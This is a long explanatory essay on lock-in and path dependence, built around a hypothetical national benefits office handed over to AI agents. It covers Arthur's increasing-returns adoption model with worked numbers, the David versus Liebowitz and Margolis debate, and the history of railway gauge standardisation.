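# Preventing lock-in of technological and economic regimes: policy approaches and their limits

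## What lock-in means and what can be locked in

A technology, economic practice or political order is locked in when it is very likely to persist because leaving it costs too much, too many people would have to switch at once, or those in power prevent it from changing. Economists popularized the term "lock-in" in debates over technical standards such as the typewriter keyboard and the width of railway track. Writers on climate policy and artificial intelligence have since adopted it, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

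### A country hands over its benefits office

Suppose a country pays unemployment and disability benefits through an agency with several thousand caseworkers and very old software. A recession triples the number of claims. The government buys AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) from a single supplier. The agents read the claims, question the applicants, decide each case and pay the benefits. They clear the backlog within weeks, and within two years the government has dismissed the caseworkers to save money.

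Ten years later, a new parliament wants human officials to decide claims from people with irregular work histories again, because the agents turn down too many of them. But the people who knew the old system have retired or moved to other jobs. The working rules are found only in the agents' settings and in millions of past decisions, since nobody has kept a manual. Employers, banks and town halls have written their own software around the agents' data format. Parliament has also amended the benefits law several times on the assumption that a machine will apply it.

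The beginning of this story is close to real events. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes American state agencies that use 1970s technology and that received up to 33 times the usual number of unemployment claims during the pandemic. One agency has said that its AI system taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Some agencies will not go as far as the full handover in the story. According to AI Magazine (2026), Missouri's social services department uses AI as an assistant and leaves every final eligibility decision to caseworkers.

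The invented parliament wants to leave a regime, which is a technology or economic practice together with the rules, skills, investments and interests that people have built around it. Here the regime includes the computer program, the amended law, the town halls' software and the supplier's revenue. Anyone who leaves it faces a switching cost, which is the money, time, data or skill a user loses by moving to an alternative. A town hall would have to rewrite its software and retrain its clerks. The agency would lose ten years of case histories that only the agents can read.

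The regime also grew stronger as it spread. Each employer that connected its payroll gave the next more reason to connect, and each claim gave the supplier more material to improve the agents. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it. In W. Brian Arthur's model, a small early lead can then be enough for one option to win the whole market.

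Timing mattered too. If the recession had come three years later, a rival supplier with an open data format might have been ready, and a country with the same laws, people and budget would now have a different benefits office. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert concludes that nobody can explain such an outcome from current technology and preferences alone. His later chapter of the same title (Puffert 2024) adds that people's forward-looking choices still matter, interacting with the conditions they inherit.

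Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a choice, measured by the cost and time of undoing it. In the first year, the government could have undone its decision in a few months by calling the staff back, but by the tenth it would have had to train a new profession. It gradually lost reversibility without any single decision to give it up. If it had kept five hundred caseworkers and a current manual, it would have paid every year for something it seldom needed, but it would have had option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. That gain depends on how much is left to learn, which can be a great deal. For example, Ho and colleagues recount that Michigan's automated fraud detection accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants and was wrong about 93% of the time.

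### By adoption or by power

So far, nobody in the story has wanted the outcome. It is a lock-in by adoption, which results from many separate choices without anyone having to intend it. If ministers then discovered that whoever sets the agents' rules can slow down payments in districts that vote for the opposition, they would have a reason to keep the system and the majority to do so. This would be lock-in by power, which holds because some actor is able and willing to stop change.

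Seto, Davis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in *Carbon Lock-In* (2016), a review of why economies find it hard to stop burning fossil fuels. They describe technological lock-in as an unintended by-product, and institutional lock-in as something powerful actors design deliberately, which serves the winners even where society as a whole loses. They expect institutional lock-in to be more frequent and more intense because politics works differently from markets.

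In practice, one kind of lock-in tends to grow out of the other. The assets of someone who owns a pipeline or a chain of petrol stations are worth little without oil, so the owner has good reason to defend the oil regime in parliament, even though it first spread through the market. The supplier of the benefits agents would be in the same position by about year three. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* makes a similar division at the largest scale, between futures in which governments lock in whatever properties they like and futures in which competition between societies produces a predictable result that nobody chose.

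The benefits office also contains three things that can become hard to leave. The first is a technical design, the data format and the agents written for it. The second is an economic arrangement made up of a single supplier, its contract, and a labour market in which no one trains as a caseworker any more. The third is a political order and its values, including a settled view of who deserves support and whether claimants have a right to put their case to a human being. A remedy for one may not change the others. Parliament could force the supplier to publish the data format and still find only one bidder. Even if it broke up the supplier, most voters under thirty might think it odd to discuss a claim with an official.

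Seto and colleagues divide lock-in into technological, institutional and behavioural kinds, and argue that trying to break one kind can increase resistance in the others. The categories overlap. For example, light-water reactors, on their reading, had no inherent technical or economic advantage and came to dominate nuclear power because of government research money and market intervention. They treat "lock-in" as a neutral term, since a locked-in regime can be a good one.

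### Two definitions, and a quarrel over the word

Economists use "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that ordinary incentives no longer shift. The economic historian Paul David (2000) defines it more carefully in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. A system enters a "trapping region" around a stable equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and stays there until an outside force alters the system or the relations among the people in it. No town hall gains by dropping the agents on its own, for example, even if all town halls would gain by dropping them together. David's example of an outside force is microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the rules governing the American telephone industry and helped break up AT&T.

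In a toy model, the country runs a trial in which caseworkers and agents share the work. Each year there is a 30% chance that the government switches entirely to agents, a 20% chance that it returns to caseworkers, and a 50% chance that the trial continues. Both end states are "absorbing", meaning that the probability of leaving them is zero. The chance *p* of ending with agents satisfies *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.6. The process is path dependent because there are two absorbing states, and events during the trial determine which one the country ends in. If there were only one absorbing state and the country could always reach it, the country would end there whatever happened along the way. Real regimes have small exit probabilities rather than none, but the same contrast holds between having one such state and having two.

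This definition does not require the outcome to be bad, and two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disagreed with David on this point. They kept the word for cases in which everyone involved knows that a move would leave them better off, even after paying all the costs of organising it. David replied that rational people would not stay in such a state long enough for anyone to study it. Suppose that rebuilding the benefits office would cost four billion and bring gains worth three. For Liebowitz and Margolis, there is no inefficiency to remedy. David's position seems better for policy, because the four billion cost results from the path the country took and might have been avoidable at the start.

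Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use the word differently in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and still treats the weather as random. Human extinction counts as a lock-in under this definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman focus mainly on values, which they argue could last for millions of years once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can.

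The two definitions agree in the toy calculation, since the end of the trial both traps the country and turns a 60–40 forecast into a certainty. But they can disagree, as they do for the benefits office in year ten. It is locked in by the economists' definition, because no one gains by moving alone, even though an observer would still see many ways the country might decide claims two centuries from now. Wars, new machines and many changes of government could happen by then, so the office is not locked in by the other definition.

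On the day in year two when the cabinet votes to dismiss the caseworkers, they are still at their desks, and a minister could reverse the decision cheaply. But suppose the observer knows that this cabinet will not change its mind, that no later one will rebuild the profession from nothing, and that other countries are about to follow. Then the long-run question of whether human beings decide who receives support has gone from open to nearly settled, although suppliers, software and rules will go on changing. On the definition of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, the lock-in happens that day. An economist would date it some years later, if at all, because the decision is still cheap to reverse.

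Toby Ord's earlier book *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible. For example, an AI agent may have full technical permission to rewrite the eligibility rules even though it was built to preserve them.

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related objection to the term "lock-in" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that it suggests a state no one can escape, and so excludes rulers who could change course but never will. For example, if the ministers who punish opposition districts became a permanent ruling party, they could still start hiring caseworkers at any time. MacAskill considers such cases central to the concept. He is also dissatisfied with defining lock-in as mere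 persistence, because a loose definition would include a pleasant society that simply lasts, while a strict one would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He uses it for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future will be. On this view, lock-in is a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold. In a footnote to his Forethought essay, he adds that "lock-in" confused people who read his drafts. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of a group that studies lock-in, concedes that MacAskill's term may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because people understand it.

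MacAskill is right about the rulers, but his replacement suits questions about the whole future of civilisation and is of little use to a ministry considering a ten-year contract. Defining lock-in by why a regime persists also meets his objection, since a ruler's refusal to change is one of the reasons. It hardly matters to a claimant in an opposition district whether the party cannot change or will not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's current best guess from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so. Asking why the regime persists helps here too, because nobody in the thoughtful society blocks the people who want something else.

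### Durability, popularity and centralisation

Some things last without lock-in. A factory may run a forty-year-old boiler because it paid for it long ago and a new one would cost more than it saves. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, and it ends when the boiler wears out. The standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, by contrast, has outlasted all the early equipment. George Stephenson carried it over from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle, and it survives because railways replace track and wheels at different times, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

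Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a technology is the best option or whether people are locked into it. Standard gauge is used on more than half of the world's railway routes, even though engineers have usually favoured a broader one. Mobile phones are among the most widely used products, yet Seto and colleagues note that owners replace them well before they are obsolete.

Centralisation, the concentration of decisions or capacity in one or a few actors, is easy to confuse with lock-in because the two often occur together. MacAskill points out that even a world dictatorship would leave some futures open, since the dictator might later give up power, though MacAskill thinks entrenchment is more likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the reverse case, lock-in without centralisation, in which many independent groups set out to settle space in different directions and global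 coordination becomes permanently infeasible. The same distinction applies on a smaller scale to the running of a benefits office. A single ministry with one supplier is centralised, but the arrangement is fairly easy to undo if the ministry can cancel every year and keeps trained staff in reserve. If forty regions each pick their own supplier and all dismiss their caseworkers, the system is decentralised but not easy to undo. Whether policy should worry about centralisation or lock-in is a separate dispute.

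### How long, and how hard to undo

The degree of lock-in can be measured in more than one way. Seto and colleagues report an assessment that compares equipment by its lifetime and by the carbon price that would make early replacement worthwhile. Coal-fired power stations can run for more than fifty years, but a price of up to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide could be enough to displace them. Cars with combustion engines wear out much sooner but would need a price of more than $1,000 per tonne. Lifetimes also depend partly on owners' decisions, because owners weigh repair costs, alternatives and expected policy before retiring equipment. The review cites estimates that the world's existing power stations would emit a further 98 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for a total of twenty years, and 578 billion if each ran for sixty.

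The time spans in the literature differ far more than that. A supplier contract may bind an agency for three or five years, while the standard railway gauge has lasted two centuries. *Here Are The Pathways* uses "lock-in" only for periods of centuries or more. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "global value lock-in" only for periods of millions of years or more, and Karnofsky has billions in mind. We can learn little about such long periods from evidence about contracts and railway gauges alone.

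A process that MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" could connect them, in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty. In the benefits office case, a ruling party would use each renewal of the supplier's contract to make the next parliament a little less able to refuse renewal.

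## How a choice becomes locked in without anyone intending it

Under increasing returns to adoption, a market can reach any of several outcomes, and supply and demand alone do not determine which. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall saw this, but concluded only that the trade would go to whichever firm started well. W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford, went further by modeling a market one choice at a time. His model, set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), is simple enough to work through by hand, and much of the later dispute about lock-in by adoption concerns what it leaves out.

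### Two technologies and a line of adopters

In one model of lock-in, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, each with a worn-out machine to replace, and must immediately and permanently choose A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone also gains a little from each earlier adoption of the technology they choose, because engineers have had more practice with it or more people share its parts and skills. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody sets prices or advertises. Puffert uses illustrative numbers in which getting the preferred technology is worth 2 and each earlier adoption of the chosen technology adds 0.1.

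| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |

An observer might know everything in the table except the order in which the two types of people will arrive. Arthur defines "historical small events" as whatever such an observer doesn't know. He gives the example of an island where cars appear all at once and drivers may pick either side of the road. A dog running into the road at a particular moment could help decide which side everyone permanently drives on.

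At first each person follows their own preference, so A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. This continues until one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, a threshold found by dividing the strength of the preference by the gain per adoption (2 ÷ 0.1). If A leads by 21, someone who prefers B gets 2.1 more from A's larger following and loses only 2 by giving up B, so they choose A. Everyone after them does the same, and A's lead can only grow. Mathematicians call this process a random walk and the two limits absorbing barriers, like the absorbing end states of the toy trial in the previous section.

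Let *T*(*d*) be the expected number of further arrivals before lock-in when A leads by *d*. Each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one, so *T*(*d*) = 1 + ½*T*(*d* + 1) + ½*T*(*d* − 1). *T* is zero at leads of 21 and −21, assuming that people who are exactly indifferent follow their natural preference. The solution is *T*(*d*) = 21² − *d*², which gives 441 arrivals from an even start. A's chance of winning from a lead of *d* is (*d* + 21)/42. This is 50% at the start and 74% once A is 10 ahead, although everyone is still choosing by preference and the outcome does not yet look settled.

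Accidents decide the outcome only when the two types of adopter are almost evenly split. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a Markov chain, also covers uneven populations. If a share *p* of adopters prefer A, a share *q* prefer B, and neither technology starts with a lead, the chance that A wins is 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)²¹). That chance is about 70% when 51% prefer A, and more than 98% when 55% do. When preferences are less balanced, the technology most adopters prefer nearly always wins, and the remaining problem is that the minority has to live with it.

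### Unpredictable, inflexible and possibly inefficient

Arthur draws four conclusions about the outcome. It is unpredictable, because an observer can be sure that one technology will take the whole market but cannot know which. It depends on small events that never average out, which Arthur calls non-ergodicity. It becomes inflexible once one technology's lead passes a threshold. It may also be inefficient, even though every person chose sensibly.

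None of this holds if adoption makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. Suppose each adoption subtracted 0.1 from a technology's appeal instead of adding it. People who prefer A would choose B once A was more than 20 adoptions ahead, and the lead would shrink again. The barriers would reflect the random walk instead of absorbing it, and each technology's share would settle at half, whatever the order of arrival. Increasing returns don't always produce a single winner either. Arthur notes that if the gains from experience run out, the two technologies can go on sharing the market. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did so until the 1920s, because one could handle grades of cotton that the other could not.

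A subsidy illustrates the inflexibility. Suppose A is 100 adoptions ahead and a government wants to revive B. A's lead is now worth 10 to each new adopter. To win over someone who already prefers B, the government must pay more than 8, and to win over someone who prefers A, it must pay more than 12. A subsidy of 5 would change nobody's decision. Each further adoption of A adds 0.1 to both thresholds, so a payment that would have worked last year may fail this year. If the government pays enough to turn everyone, it may eventually drive A out. Arthur therefore doubts that subsidies can keep technologies like road and rail freight in a steady balance.

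A government might try to weaken the advantage of size instead of paying people to ignore it. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations in which even changing the gain per adoption by orders of magnitude would not normally undo a lock-in. Puffert's numbers suggest that the effect depends on the size of the lead. Cutting the gain from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the lock-in barriers from a lead of 20 adoptions to a lead of 200, so a technology that is 100 ahead would have to compete again, but one that is 5,000 ahead would stay locked in. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff conclude that breaking out takes another force besides the market and the technology, such as political decision-making.

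### When everyone picks the worse option

Neither technology in the first table is better for everybody, so the table cannot show a market settling on the worse one. Arthur used a second set of payoffs to show this, with adopters who are all alike. The payoff is 10 + 0.1*n* for A and 4 + 0.3*n* for B, where *n* is the number of people who have already adopted that technology. B starts out worse but improves three times as fast as people adopt it.

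| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

In a simple example, identical people choose one after another between two technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. The first person would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same. By the time the ninety-first person arrives, A's payoff has risen to 19, while B's is still 4 because nobody has adopted it. B's payoff would have been 31 if the first ninety people had chosen it instead. The market is locked in to A, but anyone who knew the payoffs could have predicted this, since chance plays no part when everyone is alike and the order of arrival makes no difference.

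At any given level of adoption above 30, B gives a higher payoff than A. The total payoff to society is higher with B only when there are more than 61 adopters, because the early adopters of B receive less than they would with A. At 61 adopters the totals are equal, and at 100 they are 1,495 with A and 1,885 with B.

Suppose a government knew this and wanted people to adopt B from the beginning. The first adopter would need a payment of 6 to be as well off as with A. Each adoption of B narrows the gap by 0.3, so the second adopter would need 5.7 and the third 5.4. After twenty adoptions the gap would be closed, and the payments would total 63. If ninety people had already adopted A, the first adopter of B would need 15, closing the gap would take fifty adoptions, and the payments would total 382.5.

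| Earlier adoptions of A | People who need a subsidy | Total subsidy | Later adopters needed before B's total matches A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 63 | 61 |
| 30 | 30 | 139.5 | 91 |
| 60 | 40 | 246 | 121 |
| 90 | 50 | 382.5 | 151 |

The total cost of the payments grows roughly with the square of the initial gap, because every adoption of A raises both the size of the first payment and the number of people who need one. The number of future adopters needed to justify the change, shown in the last column, may matter even more. At the outset, the change is worth making if more than 61 people are still to come. After ninety adoptions of A, it takes more than 151, and a technology near the end of its useful life may not have that many adopters left. These figures also understate the cost of reforming late, since they leave the first ninety people with A and include no payments to convert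 them.

Arthur therefore tells policymakers that, under increasing returns, timing is nearly everything. A government with a clear favourite should intervene at the start, when a small payment can settle the outcome. But at the start nobody has seen B perform with ninety users. The table lists B's returns at each level of adoption, whereas a ministry would have only a first machine that pays 4 and an engineer's promise that it will improve. Arthur admits that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to establish, and cites the disputes of the time over solar energy subsidies. He also considers letting pioneers collect compensation from later users, or having a central authority fund the exploration of unpopular options. But a narrow right to compensation is easy to get round, and a broad one discourages others from exploring. A central authority would have to choose among a great many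 unpopular options, most of which presumably deserve to be rejected.

### What keeps existing users where they are

Arthur's adopters choose once and never reconsider, so his model explains why newcomers join the leading technology but not why a whole population keeps the same technology for decades. Paul David's work addresses that persistence. Puffert finds three conditions for path dependence in David's early articles, beginning with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

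Three conditions can lock in a choice without anyone intending it. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system have to fit one another. The second is increasing returns to using a common technique, which drive Arthur's model. The third is what David calls "quasi-irreversibility" of investment, meaning that people cannot easily recover the money or effort they have put into equipment or skills. This third condition creates the switching costs. The first two make it hard to spread those costs over time, because a user who changes one part alone ends up with something that fits nothing else, while getting everybody to change at once takes a lot of organising.

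The hypothetical benefits office from the previous section meets all three conditions, and removing one would make the others easier to overcome. For instance, if employers could translate cheaply between data formats, a town hall could switch on its own, and the loss of old skills would be an ordinary retraining cost.

Farmers can become locked into chemical pesticides without any supplier causing it. Puffert describes research by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby on an alternative that relies partly on predatory insects to eat the pests. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills these predators, so the method often works only if all the farms in an area adopt it together. In a large area, persuading every farmer can be so difficult that they all keep using chemicals. Such local lock-ins have sometimes ended when a new pest arrived or existing pests became resistant to the pesticides.

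### The case for expecting markets to correct themselves

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think very little of this should worry anyone. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) sorts path dependence into three degrees by how much harm it does and whether anyone could have avoided it. First-degree path dependence is harmless persistence, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because they once happened to. In the second degree, people later regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third degree, which is lock-in in the narrow sense that David disputed, people knew of a better outcome that was worth its cost and still failed to reach it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only this last case as a market failure, and they say nobody has produced a convincing example.

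The market in Arthur's second table can fall under any of these headings. If only twenty people ever need a machine, A is the right choice and its persistence does no harm. If five hundred need one but nobody could have predicted how B would improve, the choice of A is second-degree. It becomes third-degree only if somebody knew B's payoffs, or could have found them out, and the market still adopted A. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this combination is rare, because anyone who foresees such a large loss has a strong incentive to prevent it.

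The first of their two mechanisms is foresight by adopters. Suppose that everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually use a technology, as with a telephone network, and that everyone knows the payoffs in the table and expects a hundred users. Then all of them can see that B is better, and each will choose it if they expect the others to. But if people have to choose without seeing what the others do, universal choice of A is just as stable, because someone who expects ninety-nine others to take A would get about 20 by joining them and about 4 by choosing B. The outcome depends on what people expect one another to choose, even if those expectations are not well founded. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about later adopters can make the tendency to lock in worse.

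The other mechanism, ownership, is much stronger. Liebowitz and Margolis compare the two technologies to two towns that become more attractive as more firms move in. A landowner in the better town can offer early arrivals cheap leases and recover the money from later ones. They calculate the most each landowner could afford to spend on attracting a hundred firms, and find that the owner of the better site can outbid the other. (They give 1,450 for A and 2,090 for B. The second figure includes one group of ten firms too many and should be 1,750, but the conclusion still holds.) Patents and copyrights let the owner of a technology subsidize early adopters in the same way.

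Arthur's payoffs show how powerful private correction can be without any government involvement. If nobody has adopted A yet, an owner of B who can charge each adopter a different price spends 63 to attract the first twenty people. After that, B is worth more than the 10 that A would pay a newcomer, and the owner can collect up to 948 from the rest of the first hundred, for a profit of 885. But if ninety people have adopted A before the owner appears, the owner must spend 382.5 and can recover at most 367.5 from the next hundred adopters, a loss of at least 15. Private correction, like public subsidy, therefore becomes harder as more people adopt A, a limit that Liebowitz and Margolis do not dwell on.

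When B's owner charges for it, the hundred adopters end up with 10 each, or 1,000 in total. With the "inferior" A, which nobody owns, they would have had 1,495. Total wealth is higher with B, but the owner takes all of the increase and some of what the adopters would have had with A. This is an extreme case, because a real owner could seldom charge so precisely. Still, Puffert is right to complain that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses.

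Liebowitz and Margolis cite home video as evidence that an early lead does not guarantee success. Sony put its Betamax recorder on sale in April 1975, about two years before RCA began selling rival VHS machines in the United States. But the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. RCA offered four hours of recording for $1,000, and although Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States by mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

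The case refutes the popular story that a better format lost by accident, but it does not show that increasing returns were absent. Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it and expected a single winner. Video rental shops reinforced this later, when VHS was already well ahead. Both formats also had rich companies behind them, and buyers could see for themselves whether a tape was long enough for a football game. A technology with no owner, or with a drawback that takes twenty years to appear, would be a harder test of whether the market picks the better option.

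In a later encyclopedia entry on path dependence, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a market can go wrong in the way Arthur describes only if the two payoff lines cross, meaning that the option that is worse with few users gains more from each additional user. They think it more likely that two rival standards would benefit about equally from growth. If so, the option that is better at the start stays better, and the first adopters choose correctly. This argument is persuasive for two cassette formats but less so for a mature technology and a young one, since the young one usually has more room to improve.

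### How much people can foresee

The replies to Liebowitz and Margolis focus on what people could have known. Puffert points out that the best-known cases involve imperfect foresight, so no adopter or supplier could steer towards the better outcome. In the second table, people might adopt A because they wrongly believe it will always give higher returns. Kenneth Arrow, in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, likewise tied the model to situations where people form expectations from limited information.

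Liebowitz and Margolis answer that such cases are second-degree path dependence by definition, and that it makes no sense to call people inefficient for not knowing what could not be known. That seems fair to the people involved, but it is less satisfactory as a guide to policy, because how much people know before they commit is partly a matter of choice. A government can pay for trials or publish their results.

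David explains that pioneers tend not to foresee the system that other people will later build around their product. The pioneers in his cases acted deliberately and for profit, but they were thinking only about the product itself. The engineers who finished the first commercially successful QWERTY typewriter did not imagine manuals for touch-typing. Those who designed IBM's personal computer in a hurry gave little thought to how much memory a user would need to run several large programs at once. Liebowitz and Margolis mean a different kind of foresight, that of people who bought FM radios in the early sixties and CD players in the eighties. Those buyers had to guess which of a few finished products would be popular in a few years. It is far harder to guess what complementary inventions will appear and which early design decision will constrain them, and wanting to make a profit doesn't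 give anyone that information.

David also distinguishes avoiding a bad outcome from leaving one. Before a standard takes hold, many of the people who would have to agree on a better one are not yet users, or have not noticed their common interest. Afterwards these people are known, but there may be millions of them. The landowner in the argument from ownership can bargain with later arrivals when they turn up, but a town hall that wants its neighbours to hold out for an open data format has no such opportunity.

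British coal wagons are the most awkward case for Liebowitz and Margolis, because people knew at the time that they were inefficient. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, badly braked wagons, many owned by the collieries. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915. Puffert reports estimates by Peter Scott that larger wagons under railway control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% on the investment. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and regulations required them either to carry those wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways and the collieries could not make the change pay. Nationalisation after the Second World War put both under one owner, which soon began phasing out the wagons.

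Liebowitz and Margolis side with another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, who argued that small wagons suited British customers because they saved on road haulage. Scott replied that few coal users took small deliveries, and that Van Vleck's lower estimate of the possible savings assumed no change in regulation or ownership. Scott's case seems stronger. Even so, as Puffert concedes, nobody has worked out whether the gains would have justified the cost of changing the property rights earlier, so it is unclear whether the wagons qualify as a third-degree case. If they do not, one of the clearest known examples of waste through lock-in falls into a category that Liebowitz and Margolis call not inefficient "in any meaningful sense", which would be a better reason to doubt the category than to doubt the example.

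### What each side would have governments do

Liebowitz and Margolis put the burden of proof on those who want to intervene in the market, who must name a specific policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. They consider patents and copyrights useful partly because these give someone a reason to organise the move to a better technology. They are sceptical of antitrust cases, such as those against Microsoft in the 1990s, that rest on the fear that an inferior standard will take over.

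David accepts that late rescues are often not worthwhile, and denies that believing in path dependence commits anyone to having governments pick winners. He argued in an earlier paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. His disagreement with Liebowitz and Margolis is mainly about timing. They examine a settled market and ask whether anyone can profitably improve it. He asks at what stage of a market's growth public action would do most good, and usually favours acting early to keep options open and improve information before people commit themselves. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose test of remediability Liebowitz and Margolis use, distinguished remedies that private parties can arrange from those that need public authority, such as a remedy for the coal wagons. David also faults them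 for passing over this distinction.

The two positions differ less on the numbers in the second table than the tone of the debate suggests. Someone deciding whether to intervene after ninety adoptions of A, with a hundred people still to come, should leave the market alone on either view, because a switch to B would lower the total payoff. Someone deciding at the beginning faces a loss of 63 and a possible gain of 390. The decision then depends on how likely B is to improve as promised, which is an empirical question that no general theory of markets can answer. If failure would mean losing the entire 63, intervening is worthwhile at any probability of success above about 14%.

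Liebowitz and Margolis limit their optimism to markets because it relies on someone being able to buy, sell or sign a contract. They expect bad arrangements to last much longer where people cannot do so, and give slavery and most forms of government in history as examples. A despot's subjects might gain far more from a change of regime than the despot would lose, but they have no enforceable way to pay him to leave.

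## Technical designs that outlasted their reasons

Models can show how lock-in by adoption might happen, but not how often it has happened or what it cost. Economists have mostly debated those questions using a few old technologies as examples. For each one, it helps to ask why people chose the design, what reinforced the choice, whether a better alternative existed, and what switching cost or would have cost. People can choose a design for a poor reason and still lose very little by keeping it.

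### Railway gauge

George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway between 1826 and 1830 using the 4-foot-8-inch gauge of the Newcastle coal lines, plus half an inch to give the wheels more play between the rails. His main rivals for the contract planned 5 feet 6 inches because they thought a railway for steam locomotives posed a new engineering problem. As Puffert explains in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000), Stephenson's line then became the model of good practice for engineers on both sides of the Atlantic.

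North American engineers visited it and took its methods home, though not always its exact gauge. In 1832 New York's railroad commissioners wrote that the rails should be "about five feet" apart, and four gauges between 4 feet 8½ inches and 5 feet came into use. One Ohio company bought a locomotive of 4-foot-10-inch gauge left over from a cancelled order, reportedly because the company's promoters liked the whistle, and built its track to fit. Most of Ohio's railways later adopted the same gauge. The differences in gauge did little harm at first, because each line ran from a city to its own hinterland or to a river, and few people expected the lines to connect.

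The adopters in Arthur's model respond to the size of the whole market, but railway companies respond to the gauges of neighbouring lines. Puffert therefore rebuilt the model on a grid, in which each company weighs its own preference against its neighbours' choices. His simulations usually ended with one standard in each region and several on the continent, which is roughly what happened. In the American South, most of the first local lines used 4 feet 8½ inches, but none grew into a large network. The 5-foot line out of Charleston grew into one because the city's merchants promoted a route to the Mississippi, and railways that wanted to connect with that route had to use the same gauge.

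Some promoters wanted the gauges to differ. The backers of the New York and Erie Railroad hoped to keep southern New York's traffic for themselves. Their charter already forbade links with railways into neighbouring states, and they thought a 6-foot gauge would protect them better. North Carolina banned the 5-foot gauge to steer trade towards its own ports. The differences in gauge were therefore not purely accidental, although Puffert thinks many engineers sincerely believed in broad gauges.

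By the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine gauge regions. Puffert measures the damage by the average share of the continental network that a train could reach from its starting point without meeting a different gauge. That share was 17 or 18% from 1855 to 1865. As more grain and manufactured goods went by rail between the Midwest and the coast, removing the breaks in gauge became more profitable, and the railways found ways to split the cost. Two American companies paid for much of a third rail across Ontario, and the Pennsylvania Railroad leased lines in Ohio and New Jersey and changed their gauge. The share reached 42% in 1870 and 90% in 1890. Puffert credits the kind of private bargaining that Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

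Railways in the American South were the last to convert to the standard gauge. A railway in the middle of the region that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours without reaching the standard network, and one on the border would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the southern companies converted together. Most of them already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates and shared out traffic. In February 1886 its member railways committed to a conversion date. Trains stopped on 31 May, and over the next 36 hours crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run through.

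Gross puts the total cost of the conversion at no less than $1.2 million, or about $31 million in 2019 money. Puffert's figure of $150 a mile for track and equipment would make it nearly $2 million. Either sum was small for a railway network. One company spent about 1.6 times the yearly direct cost of its breaks of gauge, so the work could pay for itself in under two years. The conversion was cheap because most of the cost of building a railway goes into the roadbed, which could stay as it was.

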